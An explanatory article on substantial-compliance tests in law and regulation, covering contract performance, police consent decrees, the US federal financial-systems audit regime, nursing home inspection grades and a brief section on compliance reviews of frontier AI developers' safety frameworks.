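# Substantial-Compliance Tests and Remediation Duties in Binding Safety Standards

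## What a substantial-compliance test is

A regulated body is in substantial compliance when it has not fully met every requirement but has done well enough to pass a legal test. Laws that use such a test usually also require the body to correct what is still wrong under a written plan with dates. US law applies this test, or a similar one, to federal agencies' accounting systems, nursing homes, police departments under court supervision, refineries and defence contractors. The EU has a similar arrangement for the largest online platforms, and Illinois has extended the idea to developers of the most powerful AI models.

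Suppose a chemical warehouse must meet fifty safety requirements, and an inspector finds that it meets forty-seven. It has a label in an outdated format, a missing training record, and a fire alarm that nobody has tested for two years. The state could penalise the owner for all three failures, pass the warehouse because 94 per cent is a high score, or overlook the paperwork and fail the warehouse on the alarm alone. Whatever it chooses, it must also decide whether the owner still has to fix the failures it tolerates.

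### An excuse, a pass mark and a way out of supervision

Lawyers use the term "substantial compliance" for three purposes that are less alike than the shared name suggests: excusing small defects in a contract, setting a pass mark for a regulated body, and deciding when a court can stop supervising such a body.

The contract rule, usually called substantial performance, has its best-known American statement in Cardozo's opinion for New York's highest court in *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent* (1921). A builder had put up a country house for more than $77,000 and sued for the last $3,483.46. The contract called for pipe made by Reading, but much of the pipe, by then sealed inside the walls, came from other factories. The owner's architect had inspected the pipe on arrival and missed the difference. The court sided with the builder by four votes to three. Cardozo wrote that a builder whose omission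 is "both trivial and innocent" may sometimes pay for the resulting damage and keep the right to the rest of the price. The damage here was the difference in value between the makes of pipe, which he put at nominal or nothing.

Cardozo declined to give a formula for separating trivial departures from important ones. Courts had to weigh the purpose of the requirement, the owner's wishes, the builder's excuse and the cruelty of strict enforcement. A builder who deliberately departed from the contract could expect no leniency, and parties could still make every term a condition of payment if they said so clearly.

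The New York Appellate Division, an intermediate court in the same state, had earlier come closer to setting a numerical threshold. In *Rochkind v. Jacobson* (1908), it held that a builder who leaves undone work worth ten per cent of the contract price cannot ordinarily claim substantial performance. In the pipe case, the degree of compliance depends on whether it is measured by length or by value. Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, pointed out that at most 1,000 of some 2,000 to 2,500 feet of pipe came from the right manufacturer. The builder had therefore met at most half of the requirement by length, though he may have met nearly all of it by value. McLaughlin also thought that the builder's inattention amounted to gross neglect, and that an owner who orders a particular pipe is entitled to it even if the order is a whim.

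The contract included a promise to replace defective work. On a motion for re-argument, the New York Court of Appeals held in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921) that this promise too gave the owner only damages where the defect was trivial and innocent, so the wrong pipe stayed in the walls. The regulatory tests that borrowed the contract rule's vocabulary differ from it most on this point, because regulators generally want the defect fixed.

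A regulatory test of substantial compliance does not consider whether a breach was deliberate or an honest mistake. Under the federal rules for US nursing homes, which the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) sets out, a home is in substantial compliance if its remaining deficiencies carry no more than a potential for minimal harm to residents. Even a deliberate breach can therefore pass if its consequences are trivial. A home that passes may still have to submit a plan of correction, which the eCFR requires from every home with deficiencies unless they are isolated and could do only minimal harm.

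The remaining use is in consent decrees, which are negotiated settlements that a court enforces. Substantial compliance is a condition for ending supervision under a decree, and the judge needs to know whether the improvement will last without a monitor. The US Virgin Islands police department came under a decree in 2009, and a judge later found it in substantial compliance. The department then had to maintain that compliance for two more years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice announcement *Virgin Islands Police Department Achieves Substantial Compliance With Policing Consent Decree*.

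Cleveland's history explains the caution. The Justice Department found in 2005 that the city's police had complied with an earlier agreement, and the agreement ended. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio wrote in *United States of America v. City of Cleveland* (2026) that the changes "did not last". Federal investigators returned in 2013 and found a pattern of unconstitutional force, and the city entered a new decree in 2015. In February 2026 the city and the Department jointly asked Judge Solomon Oliver to end it. They argued that the police had achieved substantial compliance and a durable remedy, and that any unmet terms, such as those on supervision and community engagement, went beyond what the Constitution requires. Oliver denied the motion in May. He rejected their proposed legal standard and held that a party seeking release must first show a significant change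 in facts or law.

### Strict compliance and materiality

Some regimes do not tolerate even small failures. The US Clean Water Act makes the holder of a discharge permit liable for any breach of it. In *Mumford Cove Ass'n, Inc. v. Town of Groton* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut noted that courts had often refused to excuse permit violations as "technical" or insignificant. The size of a violation still matters at the penalty stage. In a suit by BayKeeper, reported in the Environmental Law Reporter (1998), the court found a public district liable for exceeding its permit limits and left until that stage the question of whether the violations were significant or trivial.

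Defendants have tried to apply the contract rule to permits. A New York water-discharge permit required the holder to maintain 72 staff positions and make good-faith efforts to fill them. According to *DEP Hiring*, a brief by the opposing side, the defendants argued that overtime by existing staff was substantial compliance. *DEP Hiring* argues that permits demand strict compliance. The brief is one party's argument and doesn't establish the law, but the choice of rule would change what a judge examines. Under Cardozo's approach, the judge would ask whether overtime served the same purpose as new hires, while under strict compliance the judge would count the positions.

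Under a strict-compliance test, the warehouse would have three violations, probably with a small penalty for the label and a large one for the alarm. Strict compliance would be close to unworkable as a condition for release from supervision. A police force with hundreds of officers will break some rule in most weeks, so a judge who waited for a perfect record would never end the supervision.

Materiality, a concept from auditing, is easy to confuse with substantial compliance. An error in a company's accounts is material if people who rely on those accounts might reasonably decide differently because of it. Size is only part of the judgement, since a small payment can be material if it went to a director's relative. Materiality determines what an auditor must bring to the reader's attention, but it does not by itself decide whether the company passes or fails. A report on the Kent house might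 mention the pipe because a particular buyer cared about the brand, and the builder could still collect his money. The untested alarm would matter to the warehouse's insurer even if the regulator passed the site overall. Materiality also doesn't answer the question in Cleveland, which is what the police force will do once the monitor has gone, because an auditor's judgement about last year's accounts is not a forecast.

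Some laws, such as Illinois's audit law for frontier AI developers, require the auditor both to give an opinion on substantial compliance and to describe any material deviations, which are departures important enough that the auditor must report them. An auditor could in principle give a favourable opinion and list a serious departure in the same report.

### The enforcement cycle

The test is one step in a longer process. After someone writes a standard, an auditor or inspector compares a regulated body's conduct with it and records an audit finding for each requirement the body has missed. Someone then applies the compliance threshold, the line between shortfalls the law tolerates and shortfalls that fail the test. A body that fails draws up a remediation plan, which commits named people to particular corrections by particular dates. An outsider then verifies that the corrections happened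 and that they work. If not, the case escalates to heavier sanctions.

The process can fail at any of these points, beginning with the standard. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that a review becomes box-ticking when the commitments are so vague that a wide range of behaviour would satisfy them. A reviewer may have to report having too little information to reach a verdict.

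An audit also needs access and some independence. The Justice Department said that in December 2023 Cleveland cut off the Department and the court's monitor from police information systems they needed to assess the use of force. The city believed that giving unredacted access could break Ohio law, and a court order settled the dispute the following March. On independence, Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, which inclines them towards favourable results, though they also have a reputation to protect.

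The finding has to contain enough detail for someone to act on it. The U.S. *Federal Financial Management Improvement Act of 1996* required auditors who find an agency's financial systems out of compliance to name the responsible office, the main cause, the recommended remedy and a time frame. If auditors reported only a "fail", the agency would have to work all of that out itself, or dispute it.

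Without a threshold, an inspector has to punish both the outdated label and the dead alarm or ignore both. It also matters who applies the threshold. GAO's *Financial Management*, a review by Congress's audit office, reports that auditors found 20 of 24 large federal agencies short of substantial compliance in fiscal year 1997. Despite the auditors' finding, one of the 20, the Social Security Administration, filed no remediation plan because its management had decided that its systems complied.

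A remediation plan commits someone to act, and its dates make it possible to tell when that action is late. Verification guards against temporary compliance, whether deliberate or careless. The warehouse owner could test the alarm just before each inspection and forget it for the rest of the year. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2021), a US advocacy group for nursing home residents, notes the federal expectation that compliance be continuous "rather than cyclical" and that corrections last.

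The earlier steps are effective because stronger remedies can follow. For nursing homes that are not in substantial compliance, the Department of Health and Human Services lists remedies that include money penalties, temporary management and a correction plan imposed from outside. An owner who faces no such remedies, and for whom delay is cheaper than repair, has good reason to file a plan and not carry it out.

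### Who writes the standard, and who judges it

Inspectors hold a nursing home to requirements that the home did not write. Other regimes let the firm write its own standard and then hold the firm to it. AI is the current example.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A foundation model is trained on broad data for general output, so that people can adapt it to many tasks. A frontier developer is a company or person that trains a frontier model.

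The same Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model escaping the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

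A safety framework (in the statute, a "frontier AI framework") is a developer's own published set of rules for assessing and reducing such risks. According to Homewood and colleagues, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published one by May 2025. These frameworks began as voluntary documents. Under the Illinois Act, the legislature names the topics, such as risk thresholds and the security of the model's trained parameters, and each large developer decides what to promise on them.

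It is reasonable to let firms do this because they know their technology better than a legislature does and can revise a framework faster than a state can amend a statute. But it also gives them an incentive to promise little, or to promise it loosely, because that makes compliance easier. Homewood and colleagues quote a line from Anthropic's framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. No auditor could find a breach of that sentence, whatever Anthropic did. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such options with stated conditions under which a company must consult experts.

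An auditor who checks conformity asks whether the firm followed the rule. Judging adequacy means asking whether following the rule would keep the risk acceptably low. Suppose the warehouse owner tests the alarm every month, as the rule requires, but the alarm cannot detect fumes from the stored chemicals. The warehouse conforms, but the people in it are still in danger. Congress separated the two questions in the 1996 Act by requiring the Comptroller General, the head of its audit office, to report every year on compliance with the accounting standards and, separately, on whether the standards were adequate. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction for AI and limit their proposal to compliance reviews.

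The distinction matters more when the firm writes its own framework. A state that writes a rule has considered at least once whether the rule is good enough. An outsider may never have considered this for the firm's framework, and a substantial-compliance test then lets the firm fall short, within a margin, of a level it chose for itself.

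## The three-year remediation plans of US federal agencies

The Federal Financial Management Improvement Act of 1996 combines a substantial-compliance test, an audit finding and a compulsory remediation plan. It covers 24 large departments and agencies, from the Defense Department to the National Science Foundation. Earlier laws had required these agencies to have their yearly accounts audited.

Those audits could miss poor systems, because an agency's staff can still produce acceptable accounts by rebuilding the figures by hand after the year ends. Its managers, however, will have worked from unreliable figures all year. GAO describes the Act's main goal as better systems that give managers information they can use to run their programmes. The test therefore applies to an agency's financial management systems, which the Act defines to include procedures, controls and support staff as well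 as software.

### From audit finding to plan

Section 803 of the Act requires each agency's systems to "comply substantially" with three things. The first is the federal systems requirements, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, originally set. They cover matters such as linking payroll and purchasing records to the central ledger. The second is the federal accounting standards, written by an advisory board created in 1990. The third is the US Government Standard General Ledger, a common list of accounts with rules for posting to them. Agencies must apply the ledger "at the transaction level", so that anyone can trace a total back to the payments and receipts behind it. Congress defined several terms in the Act but did not define "substantially".

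The auditor of the agency's annual accounts must report whether the systems comply. If they do not, the report must identify the responsible office, the cause of the failure and the remedy. It must also describe the extent of the failure, including any areas where compliance is substantial but not full, and include relevant comments from the officials concerned.

The head of the agency then makes a separate determination, using the audit report and any other information he or she considers relevant. He or she must do this within 120 days of receiving the audited accounts or of the end of the following fiscal year, whichever comes first. The duty to write a remediation plan depends on this determination, so an adverse audit finding alone does not trigger it.

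If the agency head finds that the systems do not comply, he or she must consult the OMB director and draw up a plan with remedies, resources and intermediate target dates. The plan must bring the systems into substantial, but not necessarily full, compliance within three years of the determination. An agency that passes does not have to draw up a plan for its remaining shortfalls, whereas a nursing home that passes may still have to submit a plan of correction.

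An agency that cannot finish in three years may take longer if OMB concurs. It must then specify the most feasible date and designate an official responsible for meeting it. The Act does not limit the length of an extension. It also leaves open whether a new adverse determination the next year starts another three-year period.

When the agency head and the auditor disagree, OMB's director reviews the head's determination and reports on it to committees of Congress. The Act gives the director no express power to overrule the head. Two agencies, the Social Security Administration and the State Department, filed no plan after adverse audits for fiscal year 1997. Social Security's management had judged its own systems compliant. GAO found that the State Department later hired a contractor to prepare a plan.

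Agency heads have tended to be more lenient than auditors. For fiscal year 1998, 19 agencies judged their own systems non-compliant, while auditors failed 21, according to GAO's *FFMIA Results for Fiscal Year 1999*. OMB later told GAO that the number of non-compliant agencies had dropped from 12 in fiscal year 2006 to 10 in fiscal year 2007. Auditors counted 17 and 13 for those years, and GAO attributed the difference to OMB's use of the agency heads' determinations. At least five agencies therefore failed their audit in fiscal year 2006 without their heads accepting the finding, and the Act did not require those five to write a plan.

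### What disclosure achieved

The Act's only sanctions are reports. When an agency misses an intermediate target date, its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, must tell Congress, with the reasons and any extenuating circumstances. OMB lists the non-compliant agencies and reports each March on how the Act is working, and the head of GAO reports each October. The Act does not fine agencies or withhold money from them, whereas nursing homes that miss their deadlines face loss of payment.

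Joshua Gotbaum, then a senior OMB official, told a House subcommittee in June 2000 that congressional attention was necessary to keep agencies accountable. Nextgov's *Congress watching over financial systems* (2000) reported that only NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department had complied within the Act's first three years.

GAO compiled the auditors' findings for fiscal years 1998 to 2007. The figures below, with 1997 added, show how many of the 24 agencies had systems that failed the test each year.

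| Fiscal year | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies failing | 20 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 13 |

The first determinations were due by the end of January 1999, so the first plans should have brought agencies into compliance by January 2002 unless OMB had agreed to an extension. Auditors failed 20 agencies for fiscal year 2001, the same number as in 1997, and 19 for 2002, so the total had barely changed when the first deadlines passed. In its review of fiscal year 2006, a decade after the Act, GAO still found that some agencies had made little progress.

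The totals also don't show that some agencies passed and later failed. A plan that ends when an agency passes does nothing to prevent this. The Department of Energy was one of the three early successes, but its auditor failed it for 2006 and passed it again for 2007. The Environmental Protection Agency passed for 2006 and failed for 2007 because of weak security over some of its information systems.

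These figures do not prove that the plans were useless, because all 24 agencies were under the same duty and there is no group without plans to compare them with. Without the Act, the count might have stayed at 20 for longer. Three years is also a short time to replace a large accounting system. Three years after the Justice Department chose a supplier for a single system to replace seven older ones, its inspector general found little progress in installing it. The department blamed funding problems, staff turnover and competing priorities. The Department of Health and Human Services installed a new system, but GAO reported that staff then had to enter more than 800 items, worth over $170 billion, by hand. The Department of Homeland Security had to rethink its project after a court ruled in March 2008 that it had bought software without the open competition the law requires.

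A financial penalty might not have solved these problems, since it would have left an agency with a failing ledger less money to replace it. OMB also came to doubt the large replacement projects. Between its 2009 and 2013 revisions of the compliance rules, OMB halted every financial modernisation project with $20 million or more in planned development spending until the agency had re-evaluated it and OMB had reviewed it. An agency whose remediation plan depended on such a project could then miss its deadlines because OMB had halted the work.

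Congress eventually added a separate duty for the Defense Department, whose comptroller must maintain a plan of specific actions under the U.S. Code's *Financial Improvement and Audit Remediation Plan* provision. The department's problem was unusually large. The Army alone was investing about $5 billion in three business systems when GAO criticised it in 2007 for lacking reliable processes to manage them.

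The Act produced a yearly public assessment of each agency's systems, which Congress had previously lacked, but it was much weaker at enforcing deadlines. Disclosure can change an agency's behaviour only if someone in Congress reads the report and holds the agency's leaders to account, which the Act does not require.

### OMB's changing definition

Because the Act does not define substantial compliance, agencies and auditors relied on guidance from OMB, which has rewritten it several times. OMB also advises on remediation plans, agrees to extensions and reviews disagreements between auditors and agency heads. As part of the executive branch, OMB has an interest in showing that federal agencies are improving.

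Gotbaum (2001), in *Revised Implementation Guidance for the Federal Financial Management Improvement Act*, treated an agency as substantially compliant if it could do four things:

- prepare its financial statements and budget reports from information in its own systems;
- give managers reliable and timely information for current operations;
- account for its assets well enough to protect them from loss or theft;
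- do all of this in line with the accounting standards and the standard ledger.

Deficiencies that did not prevent an agency from doing these things generally did not count against it. Gotbaum added charts of indicators, such as a clean audit opinion and written authorisation for each user's access. He offered them "as examples, not requirements", and an agency head could find substantial compliance without meeting every indicator. The systems did not have to be efficient or fully automated.

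In its report on the fiscal year 2000 results, GAO asked OMB for the first time to clarify the term. In October 2001, OMB agreed with GAO's conclusions and said it was re-examining its guidance, according to Government Executive's *Agencies still struggle to balance their books* (2001). GAO was still making the request in 2008.

GAO's main objection concerned one of the 2001 indicators, the absence of "material weaknesses". These are flaws in an agency's controls serious enough to let a material error into its accounts. The indicator related only to the accounting standards, but GAO feared that auditors were treating it as enough to satisfy all three requirements. It had also found several auditors using the indicators as a checklist. GAO believed Congress had expected auditors to insist on rigorous adherence to the standards and to use their professional judgement.

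An agency could receive a clean opinion on its accounts and still have its systems fail. In fiscal year 2007, 19 of the 24 agencies received clean opinions, but auditors failed the systems of eight of those 19. Some of the eight had earned their clean opinions through labour-intensive work and billions of dollars in adjustments.

At a forum of federal finance specialists that the head of GAO convened in December 2007, 20 of the 35 participants said there was little or no agreement on what substantial compliance meant. The other 15 said there was moderate agreement.

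GAO wanted a definition that looked beyond the preparation of financial statements. Johnson (2009), in *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Financial Management Improvement Act*, instead announced a "simplified approach" that targeted the most significant risks in the audit of an agency's financial statements. It replaced the 2001 guidance for audits from fiscal year 2010 onwards. OMB accordingly revised *Circular No. A-127*, the main rulebook for federal financial management systems, to instruct agencies to determine their compliance by considering categories of risk.

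OMB replaced that approach four years later. Burwell (2013), in *Appendix D to Circular No. A-123*, argued that the early rules had been burdensome and contributed to projects that cost too much, took too long and did not meet agencies' needs. The new guidance rescinded Circular A-127 and set out goals, each with indicators that placed an agency at low, medium or high risk of non-compliance. A clean opinion with no material weaknesses, for example, suggested low risk. An agency did not need a low rating on every indicator, but its head had to weigh them to reach an overall judgement. OMB removed most of its financial system requirements, according to Federal News Network's *From 500 to 70, OMB reduces number of financial system requirements*.

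Young (2022), in *Appendix D, Management of Financial Management Systems*, kept the risk-based approach and added the aim of reducing the burden of audits. Agencies were to develop their own methods for assessing compliance and could refine the goals to suit their missions. Young also softened the language on weak controls. Under Burwell's guidance, an agency with material weaknesses "would likely be at high risk" even if its accounts received a clean opinion, while under Young's it "may be at higher risk". But agencies now had to document their methods and explain any non-compliant system that increased the risks to their mission.

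OMB has a reasonable case for some of this. Dropping a rule that adds cost to a new system without improving the information it produces makes the test better as well as easier. But under the 2013 framework, the only indicator for the goal GAO cared about most, reliable information for managers during the year, was the weaknesses that the agency itself reported. The 2022 version used the same indicator. An agency that did not look for such weaknesses would have none to report, and so would appear to be at low risk.

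### Positive and negative assurance

A second dispute was about what an auditor's favourable report means. Positive assurance is an opinion that the systems substantially comply, while negative assurance is only a statement that the auditor's work revealed no substantial non-compliance. An inspector who visits the chemical warehouse to count the stock and notices nothing wrong with the fire alarm can give only negative assurance about the alarm. To give positive assurance, the inspector would have to test it.

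OMB's audit guidance allowed auditors to give negative assurance. For fiscal year 2005, auditors for five agencies did so, and only the Labor Department's auditors gave positive assurance. GAO warned that negative assurance could mislead readers into thinking the auditors had found the systems compliant. In 2007, all but one of the favourable reports gave negative assurance, and GAO cautioned that the true number of non-compliant agencies might be higher than 13.

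The difference matters more here because auditors did this work alongside an audit of the accounts. That audit concentrates on the systems that feed the financial statements, while the Act also covers the systems managers use for budgeting, planning and tracking costs. An auditor could therefore audit the accounts soundly and see no sign of non-compliance after testing few of the systems managers rely on.

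GAO asked OMB to require positive assurance, and OMB repeatedly refused. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2005) reported that OMB thought such a statement would be only marginally useful, given its other efforts to improve financial management. Positive assurance also costs more because it requires additional, more detailed testing. Auditors were reluctant to affirm substantial compliance until OMB defined it better, according to Nextgov's *OMB should test agency financial management compliance* (2006). The vague threshold and the weak form of assurance thus reinforced each other, since an auditor can report that nothing suspicious turned up without knowing exactly where the threshold lies, but cannot safely certify that an agency is above it.

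Labor's experience shows that positive assurance commits auditors to a stronger conclusion but does not ensure that they have enough evidence for it. Its auditors gave positive assurance for 2005, then failed the department for 2006 over weak controls on access to financial systems and data. They passed it again for 2007 while still reporting access problems in several systems, such as inactive accounts that nobody had disabled promptly. The auditors said they could not determine how severe the problems were in any single system because the inspector general's security review had grouped deficiencies by type. They nevertheless concluded that the department complied "in all material respects".

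### Better systems or easier passes

The number of failing agencies fell from 17 in 2006 to 13 in 2007, the largest one-year drop in the series. OMB's 2001 definition applied in both years, so a change in the written rule cannot explain the drop. The systems may have improved, or auditors may have read the rule more generously. GAO's account of the five agencies that moved from fail to pass partly supports both explanations.

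The Department of Energy passed the substantial-compliance test after fixing an accounting problem. Its auditor had found that it did not properly account for money it had committed and goods it had ordered but not received. The department improved its reports and reconciliations, and the auditor closed the finding, but a weakness in network security remained.

The Interior Department closed 9,400 probate cases and introduced a new accounting system for the trust funds it manages for Native Americans. The auditor reduced the trust-fund finding from a material weakness to a "significant deficiency", the next grade down, and closed a separate finding about museum collections. Historical differences in the trust records remained a problem.

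Justice's pass is the hardest to attribute to better systems. Three of its four components with long-standing material weaknesses in computer controls had improved enough for the auditor to downgrade those weaknesses, and the auditor told GAO that such downgrades were a factor in the department's pass. But all nine of its components still had at least one significant deficiency or material weakness in those controls. The inspector general also wrote that the FBI and the Marshals Service could not meet the standard-ledger requirement until the new accounting system was fully in place. The auditor still reported no instance of substantial non-compliance with any of the three requirements. The Act does not say how many components must fall short for a whole department to fail, and one could argue that two are not enough.

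The Department of Labor and the Small Business Administration passed after improving their computer security, although both still had deficiencies. The Environmental Protection Agency failed the same year because of its computer security. Its weaknesses may have been worse, but without an agreed threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether the three auditors applied the same standard.

Relaxing a written rule does not always lead to more passes. The 2001 guidance set aside some of the older systems requirements as inessential, yet 21 agencies failed for 1999, 19 for 2000 and 20 for 2001. Their systems were apparently bad enough to fail the narrower test too.

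Measuring improvement properly would require applying one fixed definition to the audit findings of several years. GAO did part of this by counting the problems behind the failures. Of the 13 agencies that failed in 2007, 11 had weak information security, 11 did not record transactions accurately and on time, and ten had inadequate procedures for reconciling their records. But this count excludes agencies that passed, so it omits Justice's remaining problems. Later revisions to the guidance make comparison harder still, because the number of failing agencies could fall below 13 under the 2009, 2013 or 2022 version even if no agency had installed a better system.

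## The harm-based threshold for US nursing homes

Under 42 CFR 488.301, a nursing home is in substantial compliance if its deficiencies pose no greater risk to residents' health or safety than the potential for minimal harm. A deficiency is any failure to meet the federal requirements for participating in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, or Medicaid, which covers some people on low incomes.

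The federal government can insist on these requirements because it pays for so much nursing home care. Medicare and Medicaid paid about $82 billion for nursing home services in 2008, according to GAO, and a home that loses its agreement with the two programmes loses that income. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs them, sets the standards, and state agencies inspect the homes on its behalf. There were about 200 standards at the time of GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008), including ones on preventing pressure sores and protecting residents from accidents.

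### The grid

Inspectors grade each deficiency by its severity (the harm it did or could do) and its scope (how much of the home it affects). They combine the two grades into a letter from A to L.

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread | Substantial compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy to health or safety | J | K | L | No |
| Actual harm | G | H | I | No |
| Potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F | No |
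| Potential for minimal harm | A | B | C | Yes |

A home passes with any number of deficiencies in the bottom row but fails with a single deficiency in any higher row. Scope does not affect the result, so a trivial fault found throughout the building (level C) passes, while a more dangerous one affecting a single resident (level D) fails. A home can fail before anyone is harmed, because levels D to F cover deficiencies that have not yet hurt anyone. On this scale, the chemical warehouse's outdated label would probably be an A and its untested alarm at least a D.

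The regulation does not define "minimal harm". Federal guidance, reproduced in the Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Scope Severity Grid* (2018), describes it as no more than "a minor negative impact" on residents. An out-of-date staffing notice in the lobby would probably qualify.

Three cases from GAO's reviews show how inspectors have used the higher rows. In fiscal year 2007, federal inspectors found that a home had failed to carry out monthly reviews of its residents' drugs since June 2006. They graded this F because the failure affected the whole home and could have caused serious mistakes, though it had not yet harmed anyone. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) describes the other two cases. Staff at a Michigan home gave one resident the wrong medicine for three days. The resident's blood sugar fell, and after a hospital stay the resident was less able to manage daily activities. Inspectors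 graded this G, for isolated actual harm. At a Texas home, inspectors found that staff had mistreated residents and failed to monitor residents in distress. They graded this L, which is in the top row, immediate jeopardy. That row covers actual or potential death and serious injury.

Harm was harder to grade at another Texas home, where a resident told two nurse aides about possible sexual abuse and neither reported it. The home also had no record of reference checks for four employees, and four had missed training on abuse. Inspectors graded all the home's deficiencies E or F, the grades for potential harm. One could argue that a resident who reports abuse and gets no response has suffered actual harm.

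### From inspection to termination

Suppose inspectors finish their visit to a home on 1 March and give its missing drug reviews a grade of F. They send the home and CMS a statement of deficiencies, which describes each deficiency, cites the requirement and gives the letter grade. The home must reply with a plan of correction for the state agency or CMS to approve.

*CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019), a review by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, sets out what an acceptable plan contains. For each deficiency, the home must specify exactly how and when it made the correction or will make it. It may attach evidence, such as a sign-in sheet from a training session or a receipt for a repair. Homes must also monitor their own performance to make sure corrections last, according to the Long Term Care Community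 Coalition. A plan that promised only to catch up on the missed drug reviews would fall short because nothing in it would keep the reviews going afterwards.

The federal manual for inspectors treats a nursing home's plan of correction as its "allegation of compliance". The state agency must verify that the home has corrected the deficiency before certifying substantial compliance. Serious deficiencies require a return visit, but the agency may accept documents for others. The home must also file a plan for deficiencies at levels B and C, but the agency doesn't have to verify those corrections.

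If the home has not returned to substantial compliance by 1 June, three months after the inspection, CMS must stop paying for newly admitted residents. If it is still out of compliance on 1 September, CMS ends the home's agreement. These deadlines come from the eCFR's *Enforcement of Compliance for Long-Term Care Facilities with Deficiencies*, which also lets CMS terminate the agreement sooner. The home can keep its agreement for the six months only if the state prefers other remedies, CMS has approved a timetable for the correction, and the home (or the state, for Medicaid) agrees to repay what it received after the inspection if the correction does not happen. A home that complies in July gets paid for new residents from then on, but not for the weeks when payment was stopped.

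CMS and the states can act before these deadlines, and the grid guides their choice of remedy. At levels D and E, they typically impose a monitor, staff training or a correction plan of their own. At levels F to I, they can stop payment for new admissions or fine the home. Scope therefore affects the penalty but not whether the home passes. CMS or the state must give the home at least 15 days' notice of most remedies.

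Immediate jeopardy shortens the process to 23 days. If inspectors had found the Texas home's mistreatment on 1 March, CMS would have had to end its agreement by 24 March or install a temporary manager. A temporary manager can dismiss staff, spend the home's money and change its procedures, and the home pays the manager's salary. If the jeopardy remains after 23 days, the home loses its agreement even with a manager in charge. The home gets only two days' notice.

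Fines need no notice period and can start from the first day of a breach, even if that was before the inspection. Before annual increases for inflation, the range is $3,050 to $10,000 a day for immediate jeopardy and $50 to $3,000 a day for other failures at level D or above, and CMS can also charge $1,000 to $10,000 for each instance. The Texas home with the L-level deficiency also had nine at level G. Its fine was $3,050 a day for 14 days and, once it had removed the jeopardy, $400, then $300 and finally $50 a day over a further 138 days, for a total of $91,200. A home that gives up its right to a hearing pays 35 per cent less.

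### Missed and under-graded deficiencies

An inspector's grade can decide whether a home passes and what penalty it faces, so errors matter. CMS checks state inspectors' work by sending its own inspectors to some homes that a state team has recently visited. In its 2008 review, GAO analysed 976 of these repeat inspections from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. CMS wanted the federal team to arrive within 30 working days, match the size of the state team and examine at least half of the same residents. When federal inspectors found something new, they had to judge whether the state team could and should have cited it, since the problem might have arisen between the two visits.

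In about 15 per cent of the repeat inspections, the state team had missed at least one deficiency at the level of actual harm or immediate jeopardy. In about 70 per cent, it had missed at least one at levels D to F. These included the missing drug reviews, which the state team had not cited at any level. The most frequently missed deficiencies, including serious ones, involved basic care, such as nutrition, hydration and preventing pressure sores.

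The 70 per cent figure may overstate the share of homes that wrongly passed, because a home could have failed on another deficiency that the state team did cite. The figures also cannot be treated as a national rate, since CMS chose some homes because it had doubts about them or about the state's inspectors, and 162 inspections by contractors were missing from the database. The results for individual states are even less reliable. Wyoming's 33 per cent rate of missed serious deficiencies, for example, represents four of 12 inspections.

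GAO also looked for deficiencies that state inspectors had noticed but graded too low. It found 71 that federal teams had graded as actual harm or above and state teams had graded lower. Judging by federal inspectors' comments, the state's grade was too low in 27 cases and appropriate in 22. The other 22 were unclear. Adding these 27 cases raised the share of inspections that understated serious problems from about 15 to about 16 per cent. In this sample, state inspectors missed serious deficiencies far more often than they under-graded them. But an earlier GAO review, published in 2003, found more under-grading in homes with a history of harming residents. In 39 per cent of 76 state inspections, inspectors had documented problems that they should have classed as actual harm.

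Inspectors may have reasons to prefer a lower grade. Since January 2000, a home that receives a G or worse on successive inspections has faced referral for immediate sanctions, without first getting a chance to correct the deficiency. An F does not trigger this referral, so the choice of grade can decide whether a home faces a penalty. CMS told GAO it was concerned that the policy might have discouraged states from citing serious deficiencies. The share of homes with such citations fell from about 28 per cent in fiscal year 2000 to 17 per cent in 2005, which could reflect either that effect or better care. Differences between states are harder to explain by the quality of care. In 2005, inspectors cited serious deficiencies in about 4 per cent of homes in Florida and about 44 per cent in Connecticut.

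GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009) used questionnaires from 2,340 inspectors (61 per cent of those eligible) and 50 directors of state agencies to examine why inspectors understated problems. Nearly three-quarters of the directors said that they were always or frequently short of staff, and nearly two-thirds said that inexperience at least sometimes led to understatement. Among inspectors, 46 per cent blamed the inspection method, for example because it gave them too many tasks. About 29 per cent of inspectors in the nine states with the most missed serious deficiencies said their initial training had not prepared them to grade scope and severity properly, compared with 16 per cent in the ten states with the fewest.

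Some evidence also suggested deliberate leniency. Forty per cent of inspectors in five states said their agency had at least one practice of not citing certain deficiencies. In four states, more than 40 per cent said the informal process for disputing citations favoured the homes' operators over the welfare of residents. Directors in seven states said pressure from the industry or legislators might have compromised inspections. GAO described these as isolated cases. They may be under-reported, since inspectors will more readily admit to being overworked than to rating a deficiency too leniently.

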